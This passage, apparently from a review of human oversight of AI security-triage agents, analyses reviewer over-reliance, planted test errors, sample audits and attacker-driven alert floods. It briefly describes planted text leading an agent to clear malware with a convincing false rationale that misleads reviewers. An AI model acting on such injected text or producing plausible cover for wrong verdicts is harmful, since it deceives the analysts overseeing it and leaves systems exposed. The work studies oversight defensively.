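Bono's trial doesn't show how much the agent's weaknesses differ from people's, because the missed attacks were ordinary malicious emails with a false verdict attached. Analysts working alone found them about as easy as the others. An email that really fooled the agent might also be harder for people. Yuan and colleagues' laboratory phishing pages show that an attacker can sometimes deceive both.

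An attacker who fools an AI agent may also fool the human reviewer through the agent's report. If planted text leads the agent to classify malware as an approved tool, its report will probably give a coherent reason for doing so. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees noted that language models can provide sound reasoning even when they are wrong. Reviewers should therefore be able to see the original evidence as well as the agent's account of it.

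### Why explanations may not be enough

Many of the interviewees wanted models to give reasons and sources so that analysts could check them. But *From Text to Trust* (2025), which tested AI advice on predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, found that adding an analysis written by a language model didn't significantly change how accurate people were or how often they followed wrong advice. Neither task involved security, where an explanation can point to a log entry that an analyst can look up. An explanation that analysts check in this way should help more than one that only sounds convincing.

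Most of the interviewees who discussed the choice wanted models to err towards false positives and leave the final decision to people. But in Bono's results, analysts corrected only about half of the wrong "malicious" verdicts, with or without the agent. If the response to such a verdict is to isolate a server, a human reviewer would often approve it by mistake.

Interviewees considered over-reliance the most serious of five risks that Thurner and colleagues presented. One manager said that after the model has worked well for a while, "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" Others mentioned time pressure, exhaustion and feeling less responsible for a shared decision. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they come from people who do the work, and a few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output themselves.

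### Judging before seeing the verdict

One way to reduce over-reliance is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Ghanem hypothesises that reviewers who see the machine's verdict first will tend to miss the same errors as the machine. Finding that the order made no difference would refute this hypothesis.

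Bono's trial gives an idea of the possible benefit. Suppose an agent clears 1,000 emails, of which 50 are malicious. At the trial's rates, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts would spend 14 hours, catch 27 of the malicious emails and wrongly flag 133 harmless ones. Analysts who didn't see the verdicts would spend 16 hours and catch about 42, but wrongly flag about 330. Showing this second group the verdicts afterwards might remove many of those false alarms, though it might also lead them to clear some malicious emails they had caught.

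*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests that people who make a judgement before seeing AI advice tend to stick to it. Members of the public and students at West Point, the US military academy, made an identification, then saw AI advice and could change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Having reviewers judge first may therefore replace some over-reliance on the machine with under-reliance, which is an improvement only if the machine's errors do more harm than the reviewer's.

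Hiding the software's verdict from reviewers is also difficult in practice, because a request to isolate a server reveals it. An organisation would have to mix such requests with cases in which the software proposes no action, and people would have to review those too. That makes sense for a few central servers, but not for 1,000 actions a day.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch. If a reviewer approves a planted action, the system has to block it. Layman and Roden used a very simple version of this in an experiment where two of the 52 alarms contained instructions on how to answer. They excluded one participant who got one of those two wrong.

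Ghanem recommends tracking the catch rate over time and comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is wrong. If 5% of proposed actions are wrong, the chance that 200 in a row are correct is about 0.004%, so a reviewer who has approved 200 in a row has almost certainly approved a mistake. An organisation should also count the requests that nobody decides on. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, calls the equivalent figure for alerts the uninvestigated rate and treats a high rate as a sign of alert fatigue.

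Measuring a catch rate well takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Results from a whole team over several months would be more reliable. The planted errors should also resemble the machine's real ones, or reviewers may learn to recognise the tests and check everything else less carefully.

Bainbridge objected to making a machine seem to fail more often than it does, because operators would stop trusting it. They might then do all the work themselves as well as checking the machine, as happened in one study Bainbridge cites. Ghanem responds by citing Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people became more vigilant when a machine's reliability varied. An organisation could reduce the harm to trust by telling reviewers in advance that some errors will be planted, revealing each one soon after they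 decide, and reporting the machine's real error rate separately.

### Auditing a sample instead

Ghanem hypothesises that when volume is high and the machine's error rate stays the same, people catch more errors by checking a sample of the actions inside an envelope afterwards than by approving each action. Nobody has tested this. Ghanem says the hypothesis would be refuted if the catch rate of individual approval did not fall as volume rose.

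Simple arithmetic shows that it isn't obviously true. With the same staff, a higher volume also means that auditors check a smaller share of the actions. Let s be the share they check and a the share of errors they catch in what they check. Then

share of all errors caught by audit = s × a

Suppose three analysts have a combined 24 hours, and a careful check takes five minutes and catches 83% of errors, the share of wrongly cleared emails that Bono's unaided analysts caught.

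| Actions a day | Time for each if analysts approve all of them | Errors caught if they audit a sample instead |
|---|---|---|
| 288 | 5 minutes | 83% |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 24% |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 5% |

At 1,000 actions a day, auditing catches more errors than having analysts review every action before it runs only if those analysts catch fewer than 24% of the errors. Bono's analysts caught about half of the agent's errors in less than a minute each, which would favour reviewing every action. The people who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands would catch fewer errors than the auditors. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether analysts' attention falls faster than the share of actions auditors can check as the number of actions grows.

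Ghanem's condition for refuting the claim is also too strict. Approval's catch rate could fall by half as volume rises and still be higher than an audit's. A better experiment would give both groups the same staff time and the same planted errors, then compare the results at several volumes.

An evaluation of human review should measure the harm caused by both delays and mistakes. Requiring approval before the system acts can stop it from wrongly isolating a laptop, but the wait gives real intruders more time. An auditor finds the mistake only after the laptop has gone offline, so auditing suits only actions that staff can quickly reverse.

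Auditing works better against mistakes that recur. If auditors had the 24% chance in the table of catching each instance, they would have about a 93% chance of noticing a mistake that the software made ten times in a day. The organisation could then correct the cause and undo all ten. But a sample of the software's actions doesn't include attacks it ignored, so auditors also need to check a random sample of the items it cleared.

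There is little research on whether human review catches the machine's errors in time. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested how the presentation of AI advice affects analysts' decisions, especially when one type of error does more harm than the other. Thurner and colleagues call for an experiment that compares junior and senior analysts, with and without AI, under time pressure.

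Such an experiment should include an attacker who tries to overload the reviewers. If the attacker triggers 4,000 false alerts on a day that would otherwise bring 1,000 proposed actions, and each alert leads to another proposed action, the time for each approval falls from 86 seconds to 17. A random audit would also suffer, because most of the sample would be the attacker's decoys. Reserving some of the reviewers' time for servers and administrator accounts would help with both methods, because a flood of laptop alerts could no longer use up all their time.
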